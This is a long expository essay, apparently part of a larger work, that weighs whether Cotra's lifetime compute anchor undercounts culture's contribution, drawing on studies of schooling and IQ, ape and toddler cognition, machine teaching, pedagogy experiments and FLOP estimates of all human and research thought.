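*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies, with 615,812 participants, that tried to separate the two effects. Some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. Others used changes in the law. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory school in the 1960s, and its municipalities made the change at different times. Men's scores on a later military test implied a gain of about 3.7 IQ points for each extra year. The remaining studies compared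 people who had similar scores when young but then got different amounts of education.

Overall, an extra year of education raised scores by about one to five IQ points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024), a critique of part of this work, lists the separate estimates as 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education, and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a two-point gain would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

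The estimate for higher education is the least secure, according to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*. Two 12-year-olds with the same test score may differ in ability, because every test score is partly luck. The more able child is more likely to go to university and to score well later, so some of the later gap in their scores looks like an effect of university. The evidence for earlier schooling comes from natural experiments, which avoid this problem.

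Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in every broad type of ability they examined, including reasoning and memory, and the gains lasted into old age, so school seems to do more than supply facts. But these studies compare people with slightly more schooling to people with slightly less, all of whom already have language, numerals and several years of lessons. They therefore provide little evidence about how people would fare without any of these. A year of school is also a year of the pupil's own mental work, which is already included in the lifetime anchor.

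### Toddlers and apes

Comparing humans with other apes gives a rough idea of what a human brain can do before it has absorbed much culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward moved between cups or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a gesture or following someone's gaze.

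The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans got 59%. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities, while the children were better at judging causes before acting. On the social tests, the children got 74% right and the apes 33 to 36%. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If the extra size made people better at everything, the children should have outscored the apes on both sets of tests.

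Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let children absorb the knowledge that later sets them apart. They think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Their data fit this view but also fit others. The children matched chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, four times the children's age, so human reasoning might surpass chimpanzee reasoning as the brain matures, even without much help from culture. A human experimenter also tested all the participants, which may have made the social tests easier for the children.

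### How much credit culture deserves

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, attributes human success mostly to culture. He describes a society as a "collective brain" whose technology depends heavily on how many minds it connects.

Henrich set out a mathematical version in 2004. Suppose everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in a population of N people. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and a few are better. With some assumptions about how they vary, the average skill changes in each generation by

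−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

where α is how far the most common copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. If the result is positive, skill accumulates, and if it is negative, skill decays. For a craft in which α is seven times β, the break-even population is about 620. If the craft is a little harder, so that α is eight times β, the break-even population is about 1,670. A small group can therefore lose a difficult skill even though its members are as clever as anyone else. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania apparently gave up bone tools and fishing in the millennia after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland.

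The philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this explanation in 2016, arguing that people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best expert. They also argued that archaeological and ethnographic evidence shows no consistent link between population size and tool complexity, and that other factors, such as local environmental risks, may matter more. Henrich and other defenders replied that the relevant number is how many people are in contact with one another, which may differ from the size of a single group, and that the model's main result holds under less extreme assumptions about copying.

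Laboratory evidence partly supports Henrich. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of experiments on cultural evolution, reports that improvements accumulate more readily in larger or partially connected groups. But such experiments cannot show that population size drove changes in prehistory. The sorting experiment also shows why Vaesen's point about parents matters. When learners could not identify the best performers, a method that was easier to learn usually replaced the more efficient one. The same may happen in a society of any size if children learn only from their parents.

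This disagreement affects how many minds one should count as contributing to a piece of knowledge, but it has less bearing on whether individuals depend on inheritance. A Tasmanian who learned to make a canoe from her father inherited the design whether or not population size affected its quality.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives more credit to individual intelligence. In his 2010 account, humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche" in which they reason about cause and effect. They can therefore invent a trap or a poison within a lifetime, while their prey can evolve defences only over many generations. Pinker also considers language and cooperation central, because they let people trade what they know, so he accepts that people get much of their knowledge from others. He disagrees with Henrich mainly about where that knowledge came from. Pinker emphasises thinking, whereas Henrich emphasises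 copying and gradual selection. Like Gabora's view, Pinker's is in one way more favourable to the undercount argument than Henrich's, because it traces more of what people inherit to thought.

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) argue that technology accumulates because people are capable of technical reasoning, which is the ability to grasp the physical properties of objects and apply that understanding to new situations. On their account, a learner who watches someone fit an axe head works out what holds the head in place as well as observing the movements. Without that ability, she would copy badly and improve nothing.

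If they are right, a learner redoes some of the work behind the tools she inherits, so inheritance saves her less work than it first appears to. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who prepares manioc by rote can succeed while conditions stay the same, but needs to know why each step is there to adapt if the usual materials run out. Competence in a changing world may therefore require a good deal of reasoning by each learner, all of which the lifetime anchor counts.

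Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, gives culture a larger role than Henrich does. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that people culturally inherit both knowledge and some of the ways of learning and thinking they use to acquire it. Reading is the clearest case, since it is too recent for evolution to have built a special mechanism for it. Heyes argues that imitation, language and the ability to understand other people's thoughts are also largely products of social learning, built from simpler abilities that humans share with other animals.

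*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that watching other people was not enough to teach Nicaraguan homesigners that someone can hold a false belief. They had ordinary social lives and showed no sign of social impairment, so their difficulty seems to have come from a lack of language. This is consistent with people learning to understand minds partly through conversation, but also with an evolved ability that needs language to develop.

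The toddlers' lead on social tests can also be read both ways. Herrmann and colleagues attribute it to evolution, but the children had spent two and a half years with attentive adults and about a year using language. MacLean (2016), an evolutionary anthropologist's overview of human cognition, separates two questions: what cumulative culture adds to human thinking, and how humans became so cultural. Evolution could be the main answer to the second question even if culture is the main answer to the first.

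Heyes's view is also relevant to Cotra's allowance for what evolution may build into babies, such as expectations about the structure of language. If Heyes is right, children get part of that head start from the people around them, and an estimate that treated it all as genetic would attribute some of culture's contribution to evolution.

### What the experiments leave unmeasured

None of these disputes seriously weakens the premise that people depend on inherited solutions. Pinker and Osiurak accept that people learn a great deal from one another, and the critics of the wheel experiment reproduced its gains in speed. The evidence is strongest for particular tools such as counting, but it is indirect for adult competence as a whole because nobody can compare an educated adult with the same person raised alone.

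The studies record scores, speeds and the share of people who succeed, but not how much computation inheritance saves. To measure the saving, an experimenter would have to let people work alone until they found the solution, then compare their effort with that of people who learned it from others.

The sorting experiment comes closest to measuring how much a demonstration helps. About 13% of people working alone found gnome sort, while 35% of those who learned from a high scorer became high scorers. The two figures measure success slightly differently, but they suggest that a good demonstration made success two or three times as likely. That is a modest advantage on a puzzle that some people can solve in a single session. There is no such ratio for counting, because none of the four homesigners found a general method. They had lived at least 80 years in total, though nobody had asked them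 to invent one, and a person might need a little longer than that or thousands of times longer.

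## How teaching reduces what a learner must compute

In the sorting experiment, learners were shown a method, but nobody watched them try it or told them where they had gone wrong. Besides making knowledge available, a good teacher chooses what to show and in what order, and corrects mistakes. A six-year-old would probably learn less alone in a library than from a primary school teacher, even though the library holds far more knowledge.

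The lifetime anchor doesn't count teachers' effort, though its estimate depends on teachers having shortened the learner's search. Without them, people might need much longer than 32 years to become as capable as they are.

### Finding a threshold

Machine teaching is a branch of computer science that studies how someone who knows an answer should choose examples for a learner, which may be a person or a program. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with the problem of finding a threshold on a line. For example, an apprentice potter has a kiln with a dial from 0 to 1. Her glaze runs whenever the dial is at or above a certain setting, and she wants to find that setting to within 1/1000. Each firing tests one position of the dial.

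If she picks positions at random, she needs on the order of 1,000 firings. She learns only that the threshold lies between the highest position where the glaze held and the lowest where it ran, and with n random firings the average gap between neighbouring positions is 1/n.

She can do much better by using each result to choose the next position. Suppose the threshold is 0.3704. She tries 0.5 and the glaze runs, then 0.25 and it holds, then 0.375 and it runs. These three firings narrow the range to between 0.25 and 0.375. Each further firing halves the range, so after ten firings in total it is less than 1/1000 wide.

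A master who knows the threshold can teach it with two firings, one at 0.370, where the glaze holds, and one at 0.371, where it runs. To find the setting to within a millionth on her own, a learner would need about a million random firings or 20 well-chosen ones, but the master would still need only two. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) explains that a learner who asks her own questions still has to explore the boundary, while a teacher can guide her to it.

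At a precision of 1/1000, an apprentice can achieve most of the reduction in firings without a master. Choosing questions well reduces the number from 1,000 to ten, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes as an exponential speed-up, and the master's knowledge reduces it from ten to two. However, the apprentice may have learned the halving method from others.

The master's two examples also contain about as much information as her ten firings. Each firing answers one yes-or-no question, which gives one bit, and picking out one position among 1,000 takes about ten bits. The master conveys those bits through his choice of positions. This fits Achille and Soatto's result that the possible speed-up depends on how much information about the answer the learner receives.

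If the apprentice thinks for ten seconds about each firing, learning alone takes nearly three hours of thought over 1,000 firings, while learning with the master takes 20 seconds over two. At Cotra's rate for the brain, that is 10^19 FLOP alone and 2 × 10^16 FLOP with the master. Someone who counted only the apprentice's brain would conclude that the taught apprentice acquired the same knowledge with a five-hundredth of the computation.

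### How many examples a teacher needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined a general measure of this kind, the teaching dimension. Let C be the set of rules that the learner considers possible. For each rule c in C, find the shortest list of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule. The teaching dimension is the length of that list for whichever rule needs the longest one:

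td(C) = max over all c in C of (length of the shortest list that singles out c)

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that the teaching dimension is 2 for thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. If the threshold is 7, the teacher shows that 6 falls below it and 7 does not. On a continuous scale, two examples can bring the learner arbitrarily close to the threshold, but never exactly to it.

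Other problems give a teacher a much bigger advantage, or none. Suppose a forager knows that exactly one of 100 kinds of mushroom is poisonous. A teacher can point to it, so the teaching dimension is 1, but without a teacher she may need 99 tests. Now suppose she also thinks all 100 might be safe. If they are, the teacher has to show her every one, because any kind he left out could be the poisonous one. The teaching dimension rises to 100. Goldman and Kearns use a set of rules with this structure to show that even a very simple rule can be hard to teach.

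### What the teacher has to know

A teacher can point to the poisonous mushroom only if somebody has already tested the mushrooms or fallen ill. Likewise, the master potter either did the firings himself or learned from someone who did. If he did ten and then taught 30 apprentices with two examples each, the whole workshop needed 70 firings. Without him, 30 apprentices using the halving method would have needed 300, so teaching saves 230 firings even after counting the master's ten.

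Choosing good examples also takes work. Each example eliminates some wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that eliminate all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that finding this smallest set is equivalent to minimum set cover, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A teacher can get reasonably close to the smallest set by always picking the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules.

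Goldman and Kearns's teacher doesn't need to know how the learner thinks, because the list works for anyone whose conclusions fit the examples. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the teacher usually needs to know how the learner draws conclusions. Suppose the correct rule is that y is twice x, but the learner distrusts thin evidence and halves the slope suggested by a single example. If the teacher truthfully tells her that y is 2 when x is 1, she concludes that y equals x. To teach her the right rule with one example, he has to tell her that y is 4 when x is 1. Zhu and colleagues note that mislabeling examples may raise ethical questions in education.

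They also describe a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She can't put the categories directly into their minds, so she picks informative samples. She picks better ones if she understands how students learn. If she doesn't, she can ask a student to classify a new rock and use the answer to work out what he has misunderstood. The order of the samples can matter as well. Some learning programs improve faster when they get clear cases before borderline ones, and people are sensitive to order too.

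### Assuming that a teacher is being helpful

In practice, a teacher would show the forager only a few of the 100 safe mushrooms, perhaps two or three, and tell her they were fine. She would reason that he would have warned her about a poisonous one. People reason this way all the time, but Goldman and Kearns exclude it because they want lists that work for every learner whose conclusions fit the examples.

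Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe it with a pair of equations:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

h is a hypothesis, d is the example the teacher gives, P(h) is how likely the learner thought h was before seeing d, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who considers how likely the teacher would be to choose d if h were true. The second describes a teacher who favours examples that lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and α measures how strong that preference is. Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random and apply the equations in turn until the results stop changing.

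For example, a child hears a new word that she thinks is equally likely to mean "dog" or "dog or cat", and the speaker points to a dog. A speaker who picks examples at random would always point to a dog if the word meant "dog", and half the time if it meant "dog or cat", so the child should give "dog" a probability of 2/3. But a helpful speaker who meant "dog or cat" would prefer to point to a cat, because that would rule out "dog". With α set to 1, as in the experiments, the probability rises to 4/5 if the child takes this preference into account. It rises to 6/7 if she also considers that the speaker expects her to reason this way, and further rounds of this reasoning raise it to 8/9 and on towards certainty. She has seen only one dog, and her confidence comes from what she believes about the speaker.

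Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Eighteen of them first played the teacher, who could see the rectangle and marked points inside or outside it. When they marked two points, 87% of those inside were in the corners after adjustment for area, compared with 50% for random placement. After the same adjustment, 97% of the points outside were in the third of the space nearest the rectangle.

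Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners. Students who picked two points themselves and then learned whether each was inside showed no such pattern. Goldman and Kearns prove that a learner who assumes nothing about the teacher can need six examples to identify a rectangle on a grid. Two opposite corners are enough if the learner can assume that the teacher would choose corners.

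### The cost of trusting a teacher

The same assumption can mislead a learner when the teacher leaves something out. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes. One tube squeaked when pulled. The toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a tube.

Some children saw an adult announce that she would show them how her toy worked and then make it squeak. Others saw the same demonstration, but the adult broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw the adult pretend to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

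| What the child saw | Average play time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete demonstration | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted demonstration | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The squeak is unlikely to have simply distracted the children from everything else, because children in the interrupted demonstration saw the same squeak but had reason to think the adult might have shown them more. In a follow-up, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing an adult teach an adult. This fits the model, because a lesson for another child is probably meant for someone who knows as little as they do, while a lesson for an adult may leave out what the adult doesn't need to hear.

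The toy experiment is a small case, and the children had nothing to gain from finding the light. But the result resembles what happened to the Lille students who inherited a theory about how the wheel spins and ended up knowing less about its centre of mass. Teaching reduces a pupil's search whether or not the teacher knows the answer, and the pupil may not be able to tell whether the teacher knows it.

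### Making stone tools

In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) measured how much teaching helps with a difficult practical skill, which none of the experiments above did. They had 184 students at the University of St Andrews learn to strike sharp flakes from a lump of flint with a hammerstone, as human ancestors did to make tools 2.5 million years ago. The students worked in chains, each learning from the previous student for five minutes, taking a test and then helping the next. One of two trained toolmakers started each chain, so the chains began with the same knowledge and differed only in how it was passed on.

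These are the estimates for the first student in a chain:

| What the tutor could do | Usable flakes | Share of flakes usable | Usable flakes per 100 strikes | Total quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide finished flakes only | 15.8 | 55% | 3 | 13.0 |
| Let the learner watch | 18.3 | 58% | 4 | 15.7 |
| Also slow down and adjust the learner's grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6 | 15.4 |
| Also gesture | 21.7 | 72% | 7 | 19.8 |
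| Also speak | 25.2 | 73% | 10 | 23.6 |

Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that watching was better than examining finished flakes. They suggest that the strike is too quick for an onlooker to see what matters, such as the angle of the edge. A tutor who can speak can name that angle and tell the learner to attend to it. Students who had a spoken lesson needed about ten strikes for each usable flake, compared with about 33 for those who saw only finished flakes.

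The advantage was gone by the fifth student, when performance was similar whichever method the chain used. In the chains that could speak, tutors by then gave less advice and got more of it wrong. Knowledge of the correct angle disappeared quickly, while the simpler advice to strike near the edge lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues attribute the decline to the short lessons, since real toolmakers take years to master the skill. They also can't rule out that people who only watch would eventually catch up. The experiment therefore shows that teaching speeds up early learning, but it doesn't measure how much effort teaching saves over a whole apprenticeship.

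### Showing and telling

A tutor who speaks can also demonstrate, so the flint experiment does not compare language with demonstration directly. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in an online game for pairs. The learner steered a figure around a screen and collected shapes worth plus or minus one point. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent a written message, while others replayed the round themselves as the learner watched.

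The shapes were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. In the simplest version, one feature determined a shape's value, so every blue shape might be good. In a harder version, the good shapes might be the solid pink ones and the hollow blue ones. Across 208 pairs, learners who received messages learned the values more accurately than those who watched demonstrations, and the gap was larger for the harder rules. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For instance, if the teacher collected mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

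In a second experiment with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some of the teachers, who could see only where the good and bad objects were. Their messages became much less useful because these teachers could no longer write about "pink" or "hollow". Demonstrations worked as well as before.

At the intermediate level of difficulty, teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners found the rule hard to work out. Sumers and colleagues conclude that demonstration puts the mental burden on the learner. When teachers and learners could both see the features, both found language easy to use. A sentence can state the rule, so the learner needn't infer it from cases. But this works only if she already knows the words and can recognise what they refer to. Some of the effort she saves in the lesson was spent earlier, when she learned the language and when other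 people developed its concepts.

### Where adults rarely give lessons

The participants in most of these experiments had been to school or lived among people who had. The anthropologist David Lancy argues that deliberate instruction is rare in many other societies. In the early 1970s he studied Kpelle children in a West African village that was just getting its first school, and found teaching conspicuously absent. He also cites fieldwork among the Asabano of Papua New Guinea, where parents insisted that they showed their children how to do things step by step, but the fieldworker never saw them do it. It turned out that village pastors had been telling parents it was their Christian duty to instruct them.

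Michelle Kline's *How to learn about teaching* (2015) defines teaching more broadly, as behaviour that evolved to help others learn. Her list of types of teaching, begun in *taxonomies for teaching and learning* (2014), includes letting someone watch and creating opportunities for them to try. A Fijian woman who lets her child join in while she prepares food is teaching by this definition. Kline suggests that teaching may help people copy accurately by narrowing the conclusions they might draw, much as the master's two firings narrow the range on the dial.

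Lancy replies that such a broad definition makes teaching hard to distinguish from social learning in general. The Fijian mother may just be trying to avoid a tantrum. Lancy makes the same point about a Pirahã toddler who dropped a sharp knife. His mother, busy talking to someone else, reached back and returned it to him. Kline could call this providing an opportunity to learn, but Lancy sees a parent who believes learning is up to the child.

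The undercount argument depends less on whether we call this teaching than on who does the thinking. A mother who lets a child stay beside her while she works does very little extra thinking, and the child has to work out which parts of the job matter. Converting teachers' hours to FLOP would therefore add almost nothing to the estimate for that child, even though she still learns a method she didn't have to invent. Lancy's evidence suggests that people can learn many skills without lessons, but not that they could invent those skills alone. It is less informative about subjects such as engineering or medicine, which people mostly learn through formal training.

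Teaching may also be part of what people inherit from their culture. Lancy reports that mothers who have been to school take on the teacher's role at home. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, describe an opposing view that teaching is an instinct shaped by genetic evolution for educating the young. If Lancy is right, both the content and the method of a modern lesson depend on earlier work.

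### Approval as early feedback

Adults can also help children learn by telling them whether they are doing well. Cotra mentions this in her forecast under the neural network hypotheses, though not in her discussion of the lifetime anchor. Under these hypotheses, she estimates training computation by multiplying the FLOP a model performs per second of experience, the number of examples it needs, and the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a change in behaviour was an improvement. Cotra considers horizons from one second to several years plausible, and her median estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon.

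Cotra thinks the horizon might be short partly because people can judge an action before its consequences arrive. She observes that small children mostly seek adults' immediate approval, but adults can approve of things whose benefits come much later, such as homework and tooth-brushing. A child who learned to brush only from toothache might wait two years for feedback, while a parent can praise the child within a minute, about a million times sooner. If the horizon for a whole training run fell by the same factor, so would the computation that Cotra's formula estimates.

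The parent can do this only because someone has already found out that brushing prevents decay. Cotra says that human overseers likewise need to understand which immediate behaviour leads to good results in the long run. If the parent is wrong, a child who seeks their approval will learn the wrong habits just as quickly.

The lifetime anchor has no separate term for the horizon. It takes the 32 years as given, and children spend many of those years among adults who reward and correct them. The anchor therefore includes the benefit of early feedback but omits the work adults did to learn what deserved approval.

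Cotra makes the comparison to suggest that AI developers could use the same shortcut. People could rate a model's behaviour as it learns, or the model could imitate experts. If predicting people's approval is much simpler than doing the task, a fairly small number of ratings could train a second model to predict that approval. The second model could then rate far more attempts than people would have time to watch.

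## Counting the computation that one lifetime leaves out

Step 4 of the undercount argument is the conclusion that the lifetime anchor understates the computational cost of human competence. Testing it requires doing some arithmetic and deciding what "cost" means.

Suppose a physicist spends 2,000 hours writing a textbook that 100,000 students use. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the rate used in the lifetime anchor, the total computation for writing the book is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Each student's share is about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, or 72 seconds of the author's brain activity. The marginal computation is the extra amount needed to teach one more student. For a book, that is almost nothing beyond the student's own reading, because the author does no more thinking when the publisher prints another copy.

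For human culture as a whole, these amounts of computation are much further apart, and only rough estimates are possible. The FLOP figures below are illustrative calculations from published counts of people and hours, with a few assumptions where counts were missing. The figures span about 20 orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error seldom matters.

### Teachers and parents

School lessons are the easiest part of teaching to count. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, pupils get an average of 4,560 hours of compulsory lessons over six years of primary school and 3,082 hours over three years of lower secondary school, according to the OECD's *How much time do students spend in the classroom?* The average class has 21 pupils in primary school and 23 in lower secondary school, according to the OECD's *How do student-teacher ratios and class sizes vary across education levels*.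 If each pupil accounts for an equal part of the teacher's time, then

4,560 ÷ 21 + 3,082 ÷ 23 ≈ 351 teacher-hours per pupil

351 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

Nine years of lessons therefore add about 0.13% to the anchor's 10^24 FLOP. The choice of country makes little difference, since the OECD averages range from 5,304 hours in Poland to 11,000 in Australia. Three more years of school at the lower secondary pace would add about 120 teacher-hours.

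Teachers also plan lessons and mark homework. Student-teacher ratios account for this time because they include teachers who are not in a classroom at the time. The OECD averages are 14 pupils per teacher in primary school and 13 in secondary school, so one pupil's nine years of schooling take about two-thirds of a teacher's working year. If a teacher works 1,600 hours a year, that is about 1,050 hours, or 0.4% of the anchor. But the anchor also counts the learner's nights and weekends. Counting teachers' time the same way gives two-thirds of a full year of brain activity, which raises the addition to 2%.

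Parents probably contribute more than schools. If a child gets two hours of a parent's undivided attention every day for 18 years, that adds up to about 13,000 hours, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 5% of the anchor. The two hours are an assumption, and the figure would be close to zero for many societies under Lancy's narrow view of teaching.

As an upper limit, if two adults did nothing but teach one child for 18 years, counting all their brains' computation over that time, including during sleep, would add 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This would slightly more than double the anchor. Raising it tenfold would require adding all the computation that nine other people's brains perform in their first 32 years. Leaving out live teaching therefore cannot make the anchor too low by an order of magnitude.

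These figures approximate the extra computation needed to teach one more person what teachers and parents already know. Adding one pupil to a class of 21 creates only a little more marking, but a school that takes in 21 more pupils needs another teacher, so over many pupils the extra computation per pupil is close to the average. The largest part of it is the pupil's own learning, which the anchor already includes in full.

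### Everyone who has ever lived

The teacher's hours do not include the work of discovering what the teacher knows. The most inclusive count of that work adds up the computation of every human brain that has ever existed. About 117 billion people have been born, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, their brains performed about 1.2 × 10^35 FLOP.

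The number of births is a rough estimate. The Population Reference Bureau starts with two people in 190,000 BC and assumes population sizes and birth rates for each later period. It notes that there are no demographic data for more than 99% of human history. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, found seven published estimates, from 46 billion to 117 billion.

A bigger problem is that many of these people died as small children, so adding up years of life is better than multiplying births by 32 years. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that life expectancy at birth was about ten years for most of history. Fabiano and Clare consider this much too low, because present-day hunter-gatherers live more than 30 years on average and ancient Greeks and Romans lived about 28. They get 3.7 trillion years of human life with their own life expectancies and 2.5 trillion with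 the shorter ones. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) adds up the number of people alive in each year since 50,000 BC and gets 1.65 trillion.

One year of brain activity is about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the three totals correspond to 1.2 × 10^35, 8 × 10^34 and 5 × 10^34 FLOP. The highest matches the simple calculation of births times 32 years, because Fabiano and Clare's figures imply an average life of about 31 years.

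The highest total is probably too high. To count births before 1 AD, the Population Reference Bureau assumed that every 1,000 people had 80 babies a year. In a population that hardly grows, about 80 of every 1,000 people must also die each year, so the average life lasts about 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5 years. If people lived longer than that, there were fewer births. Fabiano and Clare keep the 46 billion births between 8000 BC and 1 AD but give those people 26 years each. That adds up to 1.2 trillion years of life, but the assumed population could have lived only about 575 billion. Counting the people alive in each year avoids the problem because it doesn't require a life expectancy.

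The starting date has little effect on the total, because far more people are alive now than in the past. By Fabiano and Clare's figures, people have lived about a trillion years in total since 1650, so counting only the period of modern science still gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Including early toolmaking human ancestors also changes little. If 100,000 of them were alive at any given time over two million years, their brains would add 6 × 10^33 FLOP, even if each ran as fast as a modern brain.

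The total of roughly 10^35 FLOP is an upper estimate of the computation that produced culture, because it includes brain activity that contributed little or nothing. It counts infancy, sleep, pain and routine travel, as well as ideas that people never shared and languages that died with their last speakers. It also counts repeated work, such as separate inventions of the same knot.

### Counting only research

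A much narrower count includes only researchers. The world had 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). These are full-time equivalents, which Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025) defines as the hours people spend on research divided by normal working hours. A lecturer who splits the week evenly between teaching and research counts as half a researcher.

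With about 8 billion people in the world, this makes 12 million full-time researchers. If each works 1,800 hours a year, then

12 million × 1,800 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 8 × 10^28 FLOP a year

Extending the count to the past requires a guess about how fast research grew. The UN Statistics Division reports that the number of researchers grew by 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023. If it had always grown at that rate, all the research ever done would equal about 24 times the latest year's, or 2 × 10^30 FLOP. If it had grown by only 2% a year, the total would be roughly twice as large. At 4.4%, about 88% of all researchers would have entered the profession in the last 50 years. That fits a claim, repeated by Eukaryote Writes Blog, that 90% of all the people who ever earned a PhD are alive today.

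The research total is about 1/50,000 of the total for all human brains. For comparison, Fabiano and Clare estimate that people have spent about three billion years drinking coffee. At the anchor's rate, that amounts to 9 × 10^31 FLOP, about 50 times the research total.

This count is too narrow to measure the computation that went into culture. It omits the farmers who bred wheat from wild grass, the cooks who worked out how to process manioc, every speaker who helped to shape a language, and what engineers and nurses discover in their ordinary work. It is also stricter than the lifetime anchor, because it leaves out researchers' childhoods, sleep and other time not spent on research, which account for most of the computation in their lives. Counting one full lifetime of 10^24 FLOP for each of the 12 million present-day researchers gives 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP, about six times the total for all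 the hours of research in history.

The total computation that produced culture could reasonably be anywhere between about 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP. Nearly all of this range comes from the choice of whose thinking to include, and for which hours of the day, rather than from uncertainty about history.

### What each person's share would be

The whole 1.2 × 10^35 FLOP comes to about 15 lifetimes of computation for each of the 8 billion people alive today. One of these is the person's own, and the other 14 are those of people who have died. Eukaryote Writes Blog's lower total reduces the share to between six and seven lifetimes. The research alone comes to 2 × 10^20 FLOP per person, which is less than three days of one brain's activity.

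Dividing the total by the number of people now alive leaves out people in the past who also benefited, such as Roman builders, who used arches that earlier people had invented, and medieval merchants, who used numerals that came from India. Dividing by everybody ever born includes them, but the answer is then one lifetime each, because the same 117 billion people did all the thinking and receive all the shares. Oddly, this rule also assigns a hunter in 50,000 BC a share of the computation behind calculus, which was invented long after he died.

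People not yet born will benefit too. If another 117 billion people eventually use what the first 117 billion worked out, each person's share of the work done so far falls to half a lifetime. Nobody knows how many more people there will be, so we can't calculate each person's final share of the work behind anything still in use.

### Counting the same work many times

A supporter of the undercount argument might reject this division and count all the work of earlier generations toward a modern engineer's competence, because she could not do her job without it. This is coherent for one engineer, but doing the same for every person and adding up the results counts the same work many times.

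Suppose five potters pass down a craft in turn, each spending one lifetime on it. If we count only the work of each potter's own brain, the total is five lifetimes, which is how much work there was. If we also count the work of everyone before her, the first potter's total is one lifetime, the second's is two, and the fifth's is five. The five totals then add up to 15 lifetimes, although only five took place, because each potter's work is counted again for every later potter, and the first potter's is counted five times.

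With n people in the line, the counts add up to n(n + 1)/2 lifetimes. For 117 billion people, that is 7 × 10^21 lifetimes, or 7 × 10^45 FLOP. The evolution anchor allows 10^41 FLOP for all animal brains, including human ones, so by this method humans alone would have used almost 70,000 times as much computation as all animals combined.

Counting one lifetime of computation for each person avoids this. The total for 117 billion people is 1.2 × 10^35 FLOP, and it includes each brain's work once. In this sense the lifetime anchor leaves nothing out, because the computation missing from a pupil's figure is counted in the figures for her teachers and the people who taught them.

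Even given the double-counting point, five lifetimes is the right answer for the fifth potter if the question is how much computation it took to get from no pottery at all to one potter of her skill. The average computation per potter is one lifetime, and it is a mistake to use five as that average.

Cotra's two anchors differ in the same way. The evolution anchor includes all the computation in the process that led to the human brain, without dividing it among the animals that benefited. The lifetime anchor includes the computation one learner does using what already exists. The 10^35 FLOP of human thought would be a third anchor between them, covering all the computation behind culture. Adding it to the evolution anchor would change that figure by only one part in a million, so leaving out culture makes little difference for anyone who accepts the evolution anchor.

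### Why nobody can divide the cost correctly

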